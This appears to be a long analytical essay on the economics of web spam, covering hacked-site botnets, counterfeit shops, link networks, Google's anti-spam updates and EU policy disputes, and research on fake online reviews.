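The researchers' data on which searches attracted spam require fewer assumptions. Ad-filled sites appeared for 60 percent of trending searches that peaked at fewer than 1,000 searches a day, but for only 17 percent of those that peaked above 100,000. They were also rarer where advertisers paid more per click, even though those searches would have earned spammers more for each click. Search engines may have protected the valuable searches better, or honest sites may have competed harder for them.

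Spammers later found cheaper ways to cover such searches. *The Ever-changing Labyrinth* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2016) studied campaigns that configured a single domain to respond to any subdomain, so the spammer could create a practically unlimited number of sites while paying for only one domain. Search engines had made the older link networks more expensive to run, and these spammers responded by lowering their set-up costs and targeting rarer search terms.

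### A botnet of hacked sites

A hacked site comes with the reputation its real owner earned, and it costs very little. Moore and colleagues cite a black-market price of at most $25 for a hacked server. In *Juice*, Wang, Savage and Voelker (2013) observed a network of such sites, or botnet, from the inside. After about 40 attempts, they found a site owner who was willing and able to send them the code that intruders had installed. They worked out how the code communicated with the operator's server, ran modified copies that posed as hacked sites, and tracked the botnet for nine months from October 2011.

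The code showed different content to different kinds of visitors. Google's crawler received text and pictures about a trending search, copied from other search results, along with links to other hacked sites. The code sent people who clicked through from Google to a scam. Everyone else, including the site's owner, saw the original page. This probably helps explain why more than half of the sites that were eventually cleaned had been in the botnet for over two months. When the researchers wrote to nearly 70 owners, only seven removed the code.

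The botnet averaged 695 active sites, whereas botnets that send email spam have tens or hundreds of thousands of machines. Its operator was also careless. A month after one software update, a third of the sites were still running old versions, and the operator kept linking to sites that owners had already cleaned. The botnet was still effective. In an earlier crawl of trending searches, the researchers had collected "poisoned" results, which use cloaking to send searchers to a different page, and this botnet was responsible for 58 percent of them during ten days in April 2011. For a typical group of searches in that period, the number of its poisoned results grew from 374 to 1,089 within a day, while Google took more than two days to start countering them. More than half of the hacked sites that sent people to scams did so for less than a week, but that was long enough because each site had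 cost the operator almost nothing.

In the summer of 2011, the FBI acted against the fake antivirus industry, which also lost much of its access to card payments. From July, the botnet's poisoned results still appeared in Google, but hardly any redirected users. Until then, the botnet had sent Windows users to fake antivirus sites, and Mac and Linux users, who couldn't run the programs, to a network that paid for clicks. The operator then tried other ways to earn money, sending Windows users to the click network too from August and turning to pirated software in the autumn. In December the botnet stopped redirecting users altogether, although it still contained about 800 hacked sites.

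Wang, Savage and Voelker conclude that cutting off the operator's income worked much better than cleaning up sites. Their argument is persuasive, but it relies on the timing of events in a single botnet. Google's warning labels had already reduced the number of active results in May and June. The botnet also stopped targeting trending searches in September, so the crawl could have missed some later activity. The best evidence for their conclusion is how the operator responded to each setback. In April, when most of the old results carried warnings, the operator promoted a new set of sites and had more success than before. No comparable recovery followed the crackdown on fake antivirus software.

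### Counterfeit shops, warning labels and seized domains

Counterfeiters of luxury goods are a harder target because they can sell many brands through many shops. *Search + Seizure* (2014) reports that a copy of a $2,400 handbag might sell for $250 and cost as little as $20 to make. Wang, Der and colleagues chose 100 search terms for each of 16 brands and product categories, and crawled the top 100 Google results for every term daily from November 2013 to July 2014. They found 2.7 million poisoned results, which led through 27,008 "doorway" sites to 7,484 shops. They used a program that recognized similarities in the pages' code to attribute 58 percent of the poisoned results to 52 campaigns. At the peak, 31 to 42 percent of the top 100 results for the five most affected brands were poisoned. The share for one brand of skin-care device never exceeded about 1 percent.

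This group also estimated sales. The shops numbered their orders consecutively, so if a researcher's test order was number 500 and another a week later was number 570, customers had started about 70 orders in between. The researchers created 1,408 test orders at 290 shops. The method overestimates sales because the shops issued a number before the customer paid. But one supplier's tracking page listed more than 250,000 delivered parcels over nine months. A counterfeit Chanel shop that had left its visitor statistics public received roughly one order for every 151 visits. If each order were for a $250 handbag that cost the shop $20, a visit would be worth about $1.50 before shipping and payment fees, which is close to the figure for fake antivirus software.

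Demotion by Google seemed to reduce orders when it was thorough. In mid-December 2013, most of the results promoted by one large campaign dropped out of the top 100, and Google labelled half of the remainder as hacked. Orders soon fell, and the campaign's shops stopped processing purchases. The researchers couldn't tell whether Google had caused this or the campaign had stopped for its own reasons. Another campaign almost vanished from the top 10 in March 2014 but kept hundreds of results in the top 100, and its orders stayed high. Lower positions may be worth more than click statistics suggest, or buyers may have come from searches outside the sample, since fewer than half of the doorways that sent visitors to the Chanel shop had appeared in the researchers' crawl.

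Google's warning label, "This site may be hacked", did little. It appeared on only 2.5 percent of the poisoned results, and on average Google took between 13 and 32 days to add it. Google usually labelled only a site's home page, though the spam was often on other pages. Searchers could also still click on labelled results.

Brands could also go to court to seize the shops' domains. Two firms working for brands seized almost 40,000 domains in about two years, but these included only 290 of the 7,484 shops in *Search + Seizure*, or 3.9 percent. Those shops had typically been in the search results for about two months before they were seized. Seizing a domain through the courts cost 50 to 100 times as much as registering a new one, which cost a few dollars.

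A seizure took a shop's domain but left the campaign its doorways, the sites that ranked in search results. When a brand's lawyers seized a British Abercrombie shop in February 2014, its orders dropped at once, and within 24 hours the campaign had pointed its doorways to a new domain. Campaigns did the same for 187 of the 290 seized shops. The Chanel shop had already moved by the time its old domain was seized. Seizing the doorways would do more damage, but they outnumber the shops several times over, and a large share are hacked sites that belong to innocent people.

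The brands were paying hundreds of dollars to make a spammer spend a few dollars. Wang, Der and colleagues argue that search engines and brands should identify whole spam campaigns and act against all of each campaign's sites at once. This would destroy the sites' search rankings as well as the shop addresses, though no one had tried it at the scale they proposed.

### Cutting off payment

Every counterfeit shop needs a bank that will accept card payments, and few banks will. When Wang, Der and colleagues completed purchases from 16 shops in 12 campaigns, all the payments went through three banks, two in China and one in South Korea.

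They got the idea from earlier work on email spam. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues followed the links in spam messages through to a purchase (*Click Trajectories*, 2011). According to Boing Boing (2011), they collected large numbers of spam sites, ordered pills and software from them, and looked for bottlenecks where stopping one or two companies would have a large effect. In one purchase, the shop sent the buyer to a separate payment site with an internet address in Turkey. The bottleneck was the banks. According to the researchers' project page at ICIR, a single bank in Azerbaijan handled over 60 percent of their purchases.

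Attacking payment can work better than attacking pages because it affects every site at once, including sites that nobody has detected. Suppose the spammer in the invented example runs 100 sites. Removing ten of them faster leaves the other 90 as profitable as before. But if half of all card payments fail, each site earns $7.50 a day and needs about 27 days to break even. A site that lasts 20 days then loses $50 instead of making $100. The spammer can replace a domain in minutes but probably needs longer to replace a bank. The buyers' banks can also refuse payments, which may be why UC San Diego, where many of the researchers worked, highlighted the potential of policy action in Western countries.

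Levchenko and colleagues studied email spam, where the costs of reaching customers are quite different from those in search. But customers pay after they click, so the argument should apply to any spammer who sells by card, and the collapse of the fake antivirus trade supports this. It doesn't apply to ad-filled pages, because their income comes from advertising networks. A search company may even be the one paying these spammers, since about 81 percent of the ad-filled sites in *Fashion Crimes* carried Google's advertisements.

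### Companies that sell links

Some spammers sell higher rankings to other people instead of running their own scams. *Purchased Fame* (Van Goethem, Miramirkhani and colleagues, 2019) examines private blog networks, groups of normal-looking blogs that exist to link to paying customers. The blogs contained more text than ordinary sites (a median of 833 words a page, against 395), and up to 78 percent of their domains had a previous owner. The networks' operators evidently valued domains with an honest history, as the analysis of TrustRank would predict.

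The researchers first tested bought links by reviving 12 expired websites, leaving them untouched for at least four months, and then buying a different link package for each, at prices from $6 to $86. The cheapest packages mostly consisted of fake user profiles on other people's sites. None of the 12 sites clearly rose in Google, and two fell, perhaps because Google had recognized the links and penalized their target. On Bing, four sites went from outside the top 50 to first place for a search the researchers were tracking, one of them with a $6 package. The test covered only 12 sites and had no untreated ones for comparison, so it can't establish how well bought links work in general, but it suggests that a trick can fail on one search engine while succeeding on another.

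Van Goethem and colleagues then found more networks by following links from known blogs to their customers, and from those customers back to other blogs. This worked because customers often buy from several networks. Among 52,777 candidate sites, their program identified 3,552 as belonging to private networks, and they found very few errors when they manually checked a tenth of the sites. They counted 12,848 customers, each with links from at least five of these blogs. Of these customers, 37.5 percent were businesses, and 5.6 percent were later involved in phishing, malware or similar abuse.

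One link seller, Marketing1on1, appeared to add 3,520 customers in a month. If each bought the cheapest package, at $49, the seller took in $172,480. The researchers put the cost of hosting its 1,544 sites at about $31,000. They treat the revenue figure as a lower bound, since some customers must have bought larger packages. It could still be too high, because link networks also link to sites that haven't paid, to look natural. The cost estimate also leaves out the cost of writing the articles.

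Van Goethem and colleagues point out that getting banks to refuse payments, which worked against fake antivirus software, doesn't work here. The network's income comes from customers, most of whom earn their money legally. Selling links breaks Google's rules, but that alone gives a bank little reason to refuse the payment. The seller also gets paid whether or not the links help, so a search engine that ignores them hurts the customer first, and the seller only once customers notice and stop buying. The researchers hope that better detection will make the networks too expensive to run, since an operator who loses a network has to buy and fill hundreds of domains again.

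### Spam for ordinary products

Nearly all of these researchers found spammers by looking for something that an honest business wouldn't do, such as cloaking, spreading malicious software or selling fake handbags. A company that sells a real antivirus program and promotes it with misleading comparison sites does none of these things. Moore and colleagues also found sites with shoddy articles that people seemed to have written by hand, but left them out because a program couldn't reliably tell them from legitimate sites.

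*Purchased Fame* comes closest to covering this part of the business, since it lists thousands of ordinary companies among the buyers of links. It doesn't show what any of them earned from the links, so nobody can test whether they meet the profit condition. They are probably better placed than scammers, because they have no reason to fear the police or their bank, can spread the cost of links over years of sales, and can blame a contractor if caught.

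In two cases reported by journalists, the buyers of links were several steps removed from the spam and may not have known about it. A representative of a company called SkySnap told Gizmodo that it might have bought its link on a hijacked student publication "as part of a batch" and had no way of knowing where all its links came from. Sape, a link marketplace, told BuzzFeed News that it refunds customers when the sites on which they bought links turn out to have been hacked.

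Some web spammers don't need to make a profit. *Misinformation Resilient Search Rankings with Webgraph-based Interventions* (2024) cites strong evidence that certain black-hat techniques are particularly common among known misinformation sites. Some of these sites make money from advertising, but a government or political group that wants to spread a claim can keep losing $50 a site until its budget runs out.

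## What happened when search engines changed their rules

A company that promotes a real product with misleading pages has little to fear from the police or its bank, but it still depends on search engines for visitors. Since 2011, Google has repeatedly changed its ranking formula and its rules to demote such pages. The effects of these changes are hard to measure, because Google rarely explains what it changed, and usually only its own staff know how many searches a change affected. Outsiders can compare rankings before and after an update, but other things, including the spam, change at the same time.

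### Panda and the content farms

By 2010, the best-known content farm was Demand Media, a Californian company that used software to work out what people searched for and what advertisers would pay to appear beside the answer. It then paid freelancers, often about $15 an article, to write on those topics for sites such as eHow. When the company went public in January 2011, investors valued it at roughly $1.5 billion, more than the New York Times Company. Its articles could rank well without cloaking or hacked sites because the ranking formula favored pages that matched popular searches, whether or not they were any good.

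Google responded with Panda, an update it released for American searches on February 24, 2011 and extended to English-language searches worldwide in April. Two of its senior engineers told *Wired* that they built Panda by first asking outside testers questions about sample sites, such as whether they would trust a site with their credit card or give their children medicine it recommended. They then looked for measurable features that separated the sites people trusted from those they didn't. Panda assessed whole sites, so a large number of poor articles could also lower the ranking of a site's good ones.

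Google said that its Panda update noticeably affected 11.8 percent of American searches, but that figure measures how much the results changed, not whether they improved. A more informative statistic from Google is that Panda demoted 84 percent of the several dozen sites that users of a Google browser extension had blocked most often. These users chose which sites to block without knowing what Panda would do, although people who install a blocking extension may not be typical searchers.

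*Fashion Crimes*, a study of trending searches by Moore and colleagues, happened to span the update and provides independent evidence of its effect. Visits to ad-filled sites fell afterwards. The sites' estimated advertising income fell too, but the researchers calculated it from visits, so it isn't separate evidence. They would have missed any spammer who made up for lost visits with better-paying advertisements. Their data ended in April 2011, so they can show that the update quickly cut spammers' traffic but not that the cut lasted.

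The effect on Demand Media lasted longer. The February update barely affected eHow, but outside firms that track rankings reported steep falls after the April extension. Demand Media disputed the size of the falls, but it deleted many eHow articles and commissioned far fewer cheap ones. The company later spun off part of its business, renamed itself Leaf Group, and sold for about $323 million in 2021. Panda can't explain all of that decline, since much else changed in those ten years. But the company abandoned the business model that Panda targeted, which makes this one of the clearer successes against web spam.

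### Penguin and paid links

Google released Penguin on April 24, 2012. While Panda assessed the content of a site, Penguin mainly targeted sites that had bought or manufactured links to themselves, as well as sites that stuffed their pages with keywords. Google said the update noticeably affected about 3.1 percent of English-language searches, but again published no measure of whether search results had improved.

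In its early years, Google's Penguin update demoted sites that had too many suspicious incoming links. Google recalculated the demotions only occasionally, with a gap of almost two years between 2014 and 2016, so a site that cleaned up its links could wait a long time to recover. Site owners wrote to strangers asking them to take links down, and some link sellers began charging to remove the links they had sold. In October 2012, Google introduced a tool that let owners ask the company to ignore particular links.

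Another weakness of punishing sites for their incoming links is that anyone can link to any site. If fake links lower a site's rank, the dishonest antivirus vendor can buy a $6 package of them and point them at a competitor's site. Google maintained that such sabotage rarely worked, but a site owner who suspected it had no way to check.

In September 2016, Google began updating Penguin continuously and said it would discount bad links instead of demoting the whole site. This made it mostly pointless to sabotage a competitor by pointing bad links at its site. It also made buying links less risky, because a buyer whose links Google ignores loses only the purchase price. Someone who thinks a $49 package has a one-in-ten chance of bringing in $1,000 of profit will still buy it. This explanation fits the findings of Van Goethem and colleagues fairly well. Their test purchases didn't help on Google,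 yet private blog networks still had thousands of customers.

### Counting what a machine-learned detector catches

Google now relies heavily on SpamBrain, a machine-learning spam detector it launched in 2018. In December 2022, the company used it to identify sites that bought links and sites that existed to pass them on. Google reported that SpamBrain detected five times as many spam sites in 2022 as in 2021, and 200 times as many as when it launched.

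These are also Google's own figures, and the number of sites caught could rise because the detector improved, because Google broadened its definition of spam, or because people published more of it. The figures don't show how much spam remained in the results. Google has said that more than 99 percent of visits from its search results are free of spam, but that depends on what it counts as spam. A shallow list of the "ten best antivirus programs", written by someone who has never installed any of them, may not count.

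Learned detectors also change how spammers adapt. Nobody outside Google knows the rule a detector applies, so spammers can't simply design a site to stay within it. They can still publish many versions of a site and copy the ones the detector doesn't catch, much as the students in the ranking competitions copied whichever document had ranked first.

### A year of product-review searches

The most detailed independent record of Google's updates covers this kind of list. For *Is Google Getting Worse?*, Bevendorff, Wiegmann and colleagues (2024) tracked 7,392 searches of the form "best headphones" or "best anvils". They collected the top 20 results from Google (through Startpage, a privacy service that passes on Google's results), Bing and DuckDuckGo. They first did this on August 24, 2022, then repeated it about every two weeks from October 26 until September 19, 2023. Google made 11 substantial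 updates during that period.

The researchers looked closely at affiliate links, which earn a site's owner a commission when a visitor clicks through to a shop or buys something. Honest reviewers use these links too, but the commissions also reward people who write lists without testing anything. For comparison, the researchers ran the same searches on ChatNoir, a simple academic search engine that matches words in a fixed collection of 200 million popular pages. They also classified the most common sites by hand. "Review farms" published low-effort product lists alongside some superficial articles, while "spam" sites consisted of lists that looked machine-made.

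| Search engine | Results with affiliate links | Common sites that were review farms | Common sites that were spam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google (through Startpage) | 29% | 16% | 9% |
| Bing | 42% | 15% | 23% |
| DuckDuckGo | 41% | 15% | 31% |
| ChatNoir | 18% | 10% | 3% |

Only one of the common sites in Google's results was what the researchers called an authentic review site. Pages near the top had more affiliate links on average, and their text was simpler and more repetitive. However, the comparison with ChatNoir makes Google look worse than it should. Reviews, where affiliate links are most common, made up 54 percent of Google's results but only 39 percent of ChatNoir's. ChatNoir also has an advantage because nobody writes spam to fool it.

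Bevendorff and colleagues found that Google's updates worked, but mostly not for long. Spam sites were usually short-lived and often disappeared after an update. Review farms lasted longer, but they also often vanished for a while, either immediately or within the two weeks an update normally takes to roll out. The number of affiliate links on the most heavily commercial pages fell sharply after September 2022 and dipped again after updates in February and April 2023, but rose slowly between these drops.

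Some sites began as plausible review sites and later switched to mass-produced lists, often copied from Amazon's search results. Others were probably old domains that spammers had bought or hijacked. Both methods give a spammer an established reputation to exploit until the next update. Magazines were the most frequent newcomers among the common sites, and several seemed to have added a weak review section to an otherwise respectable site.

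In the paper's data, Google ended the year with somewhat less affiliate spam than it started with, and by the last two collections it had begun to rank pages with many affiliate links lower than before. Bing improved more, though from a worse position. Between February and August 2023, the number of affiliate links on the most commercial pages in its results fell by almost 70 percent. Over the year, the vocabulary of the pages in all the search engines' results became steadily more repetitive, which suggests that spammers and review farms were replacing crude link lists with smoother but still empty text.

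The study is weakest at showing that the updates caused these changes. The researchers saw the largest effect after two updates in August and September 2022, but they had only one collection from before those updates and no other until late October. Google also released a broad ranking update and a spam update in that gap. The later collections were more frequent, but there were so many updates that some changes were likely to coincide with one by chance. If each of the 11 updates took two weeks and none overlapped, Google was rolling one out for 22 of the 56 weeks. A spam site that disappeared at a random time would then have had an almost 40 percent chance of doing so during an update.

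The searches also come from a part of the web where the incentive to cheat is unusually strong, and the study weights "best anvils" the same as "best headphones". It therefore can't show how much spam an average person saw, or how well Google did on news or medical searches. The classification was also uncertain. The two researchers who labelled the sites disagreed in seven cases about whether a site was a magazine or a review farm, and in five about whether it was a farm or spam. They resolved these disagreements in the site's favour.

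### The rules of March 2024

On March 5, 2024, Google released a large ranking update and rules against three practices: buying expired domains for their reputation, mass-producing pages, and publishing other people's content on a trusted site. The rule on mass production replaced one against automatically generated content. Google (2024) explained that it had become hard to tell whether low-quality pages were written purely by machines, so the new rule covers pages mass-produced mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines wrote them. Google therefore doesn't have to recognize AI-written text, but it does have to judge the publisher's purpose.

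Google had predicted that its changes would reduce "low-quality, unoriginal content" in search results by 40 percent, and in April it announced a 45 percent reduction. Outsiders can't reproduce that figure because Google didn't publish the searches it used or how it judged quality. The prediction also included the effect of earlier work going back to 2022, so the 45 percent shouldn't be credited to the March update alone. Part of it may be the same improvement that Bevendorff and colleagues observed in 2022 and 2023.

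People kept mass-producing pages. More than two years later, Montti (2026), in *Reports Indicate Google's Spam Update Focused On SEO AI Content*, described reports that Google's August 2026 update again targeted mass-generated AI content. Lily Ray, a search consultant who works with companies whose sites have been demoted, calls such content the most common factor in the cases she examined in 2026. Her clients aren't a random sample, and consultancies like hers sell recovery work, but her account suggests that many publishers still thought the practice was worth trying.

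The rule on trusted sites, which took effect on May 5, 2024, dealt with a weakness in Google's method. Google generally assumes that a new page is about as good as the other pages on its domain. The assumption is useful because Google has to rank new pages before it knows how readers will respond to them. But it also lets a casino company's page on a newspaper's site benefit from the newspaper's reputation.

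At first, the rule covered only pages that the host published with little or no oversight. Publishers and their partners then argued to Google that arrangements such as licensing deals and partial ownership made the content the host's own work. Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (November 2024) declared that no amount of involvement by the host would excuse the practice. It also warned that moving a penalized section elsewhere on the same domain could bring a wider penalty, and that moving it to another trusted site could create the same problem there. Moving it to a new domain with no reputation was usually acceptable, as long as the old site didn't redirect visitors to it.

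### Wrongly demoted sites and the European inquiry

Every detector makes some mistakes. The 2006 program by Ntoulas and colleagues wrongly flagged 1.3 percent of good pages, or about 13,000 in every million. Such mistakes can hurt an honest owner more than a correct decision hurts a spammer, because the owner may have spent ten years on a single site, while the spammer may have a hundred sites and can replace one for $10.

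HouseFresh, a small site that tests air purifiers, reported in 2024 that it had lost 91 percent of its traffic from Google. It blamed Google for favouring large publishers that recommended purifiers without testing them. A site can also lose traffic because its competitors improve, so the drop doesn't prove that Google misjudged HouseFresh. Owners in this position have little chance of finding out the cause. Google notifies an owner when a human reviewer has imposed a penalty, called a manual action, and the owner can ask for reconsideration. If an automatic update lowers a site's ranking, the owner gets no notice and cannot appeal.

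The rule on trusted sites relied on manual actions, so publishers knew what had happened to them and could complain. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that sponsored sections and product recommendations are ordinary sources of income for news organizations. A manual action could remove them from search almost overnight. On November 13, 2025, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Markets Act, a law that restricts how very large technology companies treat businesses that depend on them. The Commission was concerned that the rule affected "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites" (JURIST, *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy*, 2025). Google replied that the inquiry risked making search results worse, according to RTÉ.

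Both sides have a reasonable case. A newspaper needs to be able to earn money from partners, and Google has an obvious conflict of interest when it penalizes other companies' commercial content. But if a search engine can't act against advertisers that rent a publisher's reputation, it will push more advertisers towards doing so.

Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Adjust Its Site Reputation Abuse Policy For EU News Sites* (2026) reported that Google offered changes to the policy in May 2026. Google announced a new arrangement in August. Its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) explains that from August 30, manual actions under the policy no longer affect results for people searching from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site, so that over time it ranks on its own merits.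 *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30* (Rijo, 2026) compares this to withdrawing a subsidy rather than imposing a penalty. A casino page on a newspaper's site might end up in a similar position either way, but separation is slower because the section doesn't lose the benefit of its host's reputation immediately. Google gives no timetable.

Under the revised rule, Google's reviewers also once again consider whether the host contributed enough input or editorial oversight for the section to count as part of the main site, a factor the November 2024 version had dismissed as irrelevant. European sites get faster answers to their appeals, with more detailed reasons, and eligible sites anywhere can take a dispute to mediation after asking for reconsideration.

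The Commission welcomed what it called the "repeal" of the policy, although Google describes the change as an adjustment and still applies penalties elsewhere. According to Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026), the Commission said it would monitor whether the new version complied with the law but didn't say it had closed the case. Google's published rules still had separate European provisions in November 2026.

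Because the same page can now carry a penalty in Boston but not in Berlin, researchers have an unusual chance to measure a penalty's effect. They could track the page's rank in both places and use the European results to estimate what would have happened without the penalty. The comparison would be imperfect, because Google may also separate the section from the rest of the site in Europe and local competitors differ, but it would be stronger than most earlier before-and-after studies.

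### AI answers come under the spam rules

Google extended its definition of spam to AI-generated answers in May 2026 by changing only one introductory sentence, as Schwartz shows in *Google confirms spam policies apply to AI Overviews and AI Mode*. The definition now clearly covers a company that puts false praise for its antivirus program on low-ranking pages in the hope that Google's AI will read them anyway.

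The detailed rules have changed much less. Google still defines keyword stuffing, link spam and mass-produced pages by their effect or intended effect on search rankings, and it has no separate category for content aimed at AI answers. As before, a site that breaks the rules may rank lower or disappear from the results. The penalty works best when the manipulator owns the site. If a vendor plants a false claim in an otherwise honest forum, demoting the forum punishes everyone else who posts there. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on the difficulty of stopping manipulation at its source. The rules also cover only Google Search, so ChatGPT or Perplexity can still use a page that Google has demoted, unless they rely on Google to find it.

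Google's first spam update after the new wording began on June 24 and took about two days. It applied worldwide and in every language (Southern, 2026, *Google Begins Rolling Out The June 2026 Spam Update*). Two more updates followed, on August 18 and September 24. The last took almost 14 days, and Google didn't disclose which sites or how many searches it affected (Rijo, 2026, *Google's spam update ends after nearly 14 days; violating sites risk demotion*). In 2011 and 2012, Google had published the percentage of searches affected.

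The updates became more frequent. The June update began 92 days after the previous one in March, the August update 55 days after that, and the September update 37 days later. The hypothetical spam site costs $200 to set up and earns $15 a day. If it started at one update and Google removed it at the next, it would have made a profit of $1,180 between March and June, but only $355 between August and September. More frequent updates therefore reduce the profit considerably if each one catches the site, but the site still makes money.

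The best available data on AI answers concern companies that publish "best of" lists and put their own product first. Many of these sites had already lost visibility in ordinary search early in the year. Search Engine Land reported that visibility fell 30 to 50 percent within weeks at several software companies, mostly in the sections with these lists. Google didn't confirm that it had targeted them.

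Ray then examined Google's AI answers to 100 searches for business software on three dates between April and June 2026. She concludes in *Why Calling Yourself the Best Could Be Helping Your Competitors Win* that Google had changed how its AI treats self-promoting lists. An answer might cite a company's list but recommend the competitors on it. Rijo (2026), in *Google AI Overviews cut self-ranking listicle citations 38%, Lily Ray finds*, reports that citations of such lists fell by 38 percent, and that 83 percent of the answers that cited one didn't recommend the company that had written it.

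If so, these companies were getting citations without endorsement, which is little benefit from a list that also advertises their competitors. But the 83 percent should be compared with chance. An answer that picked two products at random from a list of ten would leave out the list's author 80 percent of the time. The fall in citations is better evidence of a change, but Ray's dates fall before and after the new wording and she had no comparison group, so the study can't establish that the policy caused the fall. The June update is an even less certain explanation because it began only in the last week of that month.

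Other data suggest there was no general decline. PPC Land reports that the consultant Kevin Indig analyzed a broader sample and found that traffic to companies' own lists had risen by a median of 38 percent since January. It also reports that Peec, which tracks brands in AI answers, found no drop in citations of self-promoting lists across ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and other systems, including Google's AI Overviews. These findings are consistent with the losses earlier in the year if Google acted only against the worst offenders, such as sites that published hundreds of unedited AI-written lists. They fit less well with a general change in how AI answers treat the format.

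In October, Google's John Mueller responded to a question about lists and other quick ways to appear in AI search by saying that Google's systems would eventually catch up (Schwartz, 2026, *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*). Google's Panda and Penguin updates make that plausible for its own results. But Mueller gave no date, and a company that can publish such a list in an afternoon needs only a few sales to profit from it before Google's systems catch up.

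## Field studies and experiments on fake reviews

A company can also buy fake reviews on the shopping and travel sites where customers buy. Economists have measured this trade more precisely than most kinds of web spam, because marketplaces publish each product's ratings, price and sales rank, and because many sellers recruit fake reviewers in groups that are easy to find.

### What a good rating is worth

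Michael Luca, an economist at Harvard Business School, estimated in *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* (2011) that an extra star on Yelp, a site where customers review local businesses, raises a restaurant's revenue by 5 to 9 percent. Simply comparing ratings with revenue can't isolate this effect, because good restaurants would earn more than bad ones even if nobody read reviews. Luca instead made use of Yelp's rounding of average ratings to the nearest half star. A restaurant averaging 3.24 shows 3 stars and one averaging 3.26 shows 3.5, although their customers like them about equally. He compared the revenue of restaurants on either side of such thresholds, using state records from Washington. The effect came from independent restaurants; ratings made no difference to chains, probably because their customers already know what to expect.

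Suppose an independent restaurant takes $500,000 a year and has 20 reviews averaging 3.2, which Yelp shows as 3 stars. One fake five-star review lifts the average to 3.29 and the displayed rating to 3.5. By Luca's estimate, that half star is worth between $12,500 and $22,500 a year. (The same arithmetic is a threat to his method, which would break down if many restaurants near a threshold bought their way across it.)

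*The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports a randomized experiment on how much a seller's record is worth. One of the researchers, John Swanson, sold vintage postcards on eBay and had a feedback score of more than 2,000, with a single complaint. He paired similar lots and randomly chose which of each pair to sell under his usual name and which under one of seven new names. He gave buyers the same service under every name. In the 198 usable pairs, 63 percent of the lots under the established name sold, compared with 56 percent of those under the new names. After allowing for the unsold lots, the researchers estimated that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1 percent more.

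That estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from just below zero to 17 percent, and it comes to about a dollar a sale on lots with an average opening bid of $13. But it fits the theory of cheap pseudonyms, in which honest newcomers have to accept worse terms because they are new.

### Which hotels and restaurants cheat

Mayzlin, Dover and Chevalier (2014), in *Promotional Reviews*, compared two travel sites rather than trying to identify individual fakes, because a good fake looks like a real review. Anyone can review a hotel on TripAdvisor, while Expedia accepts a review only from someone who booked at least one night at the hotel through Expedia in the previous six months. Faking a review on Expedia therefore requires paying for a room night and leaves a credit card record.

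The researchers tested whether the gap in bad reviews between TripAdvisor and Expedia was wider for some hotels than for others. Comparing only hotels or only sites would not prove fraud, because a hotel with many bad reviews may just be bad, and the two sites may attract different people. As an invented example, suppose that for hotels with no close neighbor, 25 percent of reviews on TripAdvisor and 20 percent on Expedia are bad. That 5-point gap reflects the different users. Suppose the shares are 32 and 22 percent for hotels with a competitor within half a kilometer. These hotels may be slightly worse, but the gap has also doubled, and the method attributes the extra 5 points to fake reviews.

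Mayzlin and her colleagues expected independent hotels with small owners to cheat more, because a company with many hotels risks a scandal that damages all of them. They estimated that an independent hotel with a small owner had seven more fake positive reviews on TripAdvisor than a chain hotel with a large owner, and that a hotel next to such an independent had six more fake negative reviews than an isolated hotel. The average hotel had 120 TripAdvisor reviews, 30 of them with one or two stars, so six fakes would be a fifth of its bad reviews.

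The method assumes that TripAdvisor's users do not favor independent hotels. If they do, that could explain some of the seven positive reviews. It is harder to think of an innocent reason for them to dislike hotels next to independent ones. The estimates also leave out any faking that all kinds of hotel do equally.

Luca and Georgios Zervas studied restaurants in *Fake It Till You Make It* (2016). They used the roughly 16 percent of reviews that Yelp's software had filtered as suspicious to stand in for fakes. According to Alabama Public Radio (2013), they found that restaurants with few or poor reviews were more likely to post fake praise of themselves, and that those with more local competition might also post fake attacks on their competitors. Chain restaurants, which gain little from Yelp, were less likely to cheat.

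The filter must miss some fakes and catch some honest reviews, so the 16 percent doesn't measure fraud. Comparisons between restaurants are more reliable, provided the filter makes similar mistakes for all of them. If it is more likely to flag reviews by people who have written few, a restaurant popular with newcomers to Yelp would look more dishonest than it is.

### Watching sellers buy reviews for Amazon products

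For *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2021), He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio observed sellers buying reviews directly, rather than relying on a proxy. Between March and October 2020, they found about 23 Facebook groups a day trading in Amazon reviews. The average group had 16,000 members, many of whom belonged to several groups, and 568 requests for reviews a day.

A seller would post a picture of a product, and a member would buy it on Amazon, write a five-star review and get a refund through PayPal. About 15 percent of the products came with an extra payment, which averaged $6.24. Sellers told reviewers what to search for instead of sending them a link, which Amazon might have noticed. They typically asked reviewers to wait ten days before posting, encouraged them to write at length and add photos, and recruited only people in the United States who had reviewed products before.

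Research assistants picked about 1,500 products from such groups between October 2019 and June 2020. Only 94 were in their first month on Amazon, and their average rating was 4.4 stars, slightly higher than that of competing products. These figures seem to conflict with the finding that weak restaurants cheat more, but earlier campaigns may have inflated the ratings, and the products' sales had typically been falling for weeks.

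The refund makes a fake review look expensive, but the seller gets most of the price back from Amazon. Let P be the price, m the share of the price left after production costs, t the sales tax rate, f PayPal's fee and c Amazon's commission. With no extra payment, one fake review costs the seller:

P × (1 − m + t + f + c)

Each genuine sale earns P × (m − c), so the number of extra sales needed to pay for the review is:

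(1 − m + t + f + c)/(m − c)

The price cancels out of the break-even calculation. Suppose a $25 product costs $15 to make, so m is 0.4. With tax at 6.56 percent, PayPal's fee at 2.9 percent and commission at 8 percent, a fake review costs $19.37 and a sale earns $8, so the review pays for itself after 2.4 sales. If the product cost $20 to make, the seller would need 8.1 sales, so at a given price, fake reviews are most profitable for the sellers with the lowest production costs.

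Once a campaign began, the average rating of new reviews rose from about 4.3 to 4.5 stars, and the number of weekly reviews nearly doubled. Weekly sales rose from about 16 units to 20, but this includes the paid reviewers' own purchases. Ratings started to fall back after two weeks. The products also moved up in Amazon's search results and had largely kept those positions two months after the campaigns ended.

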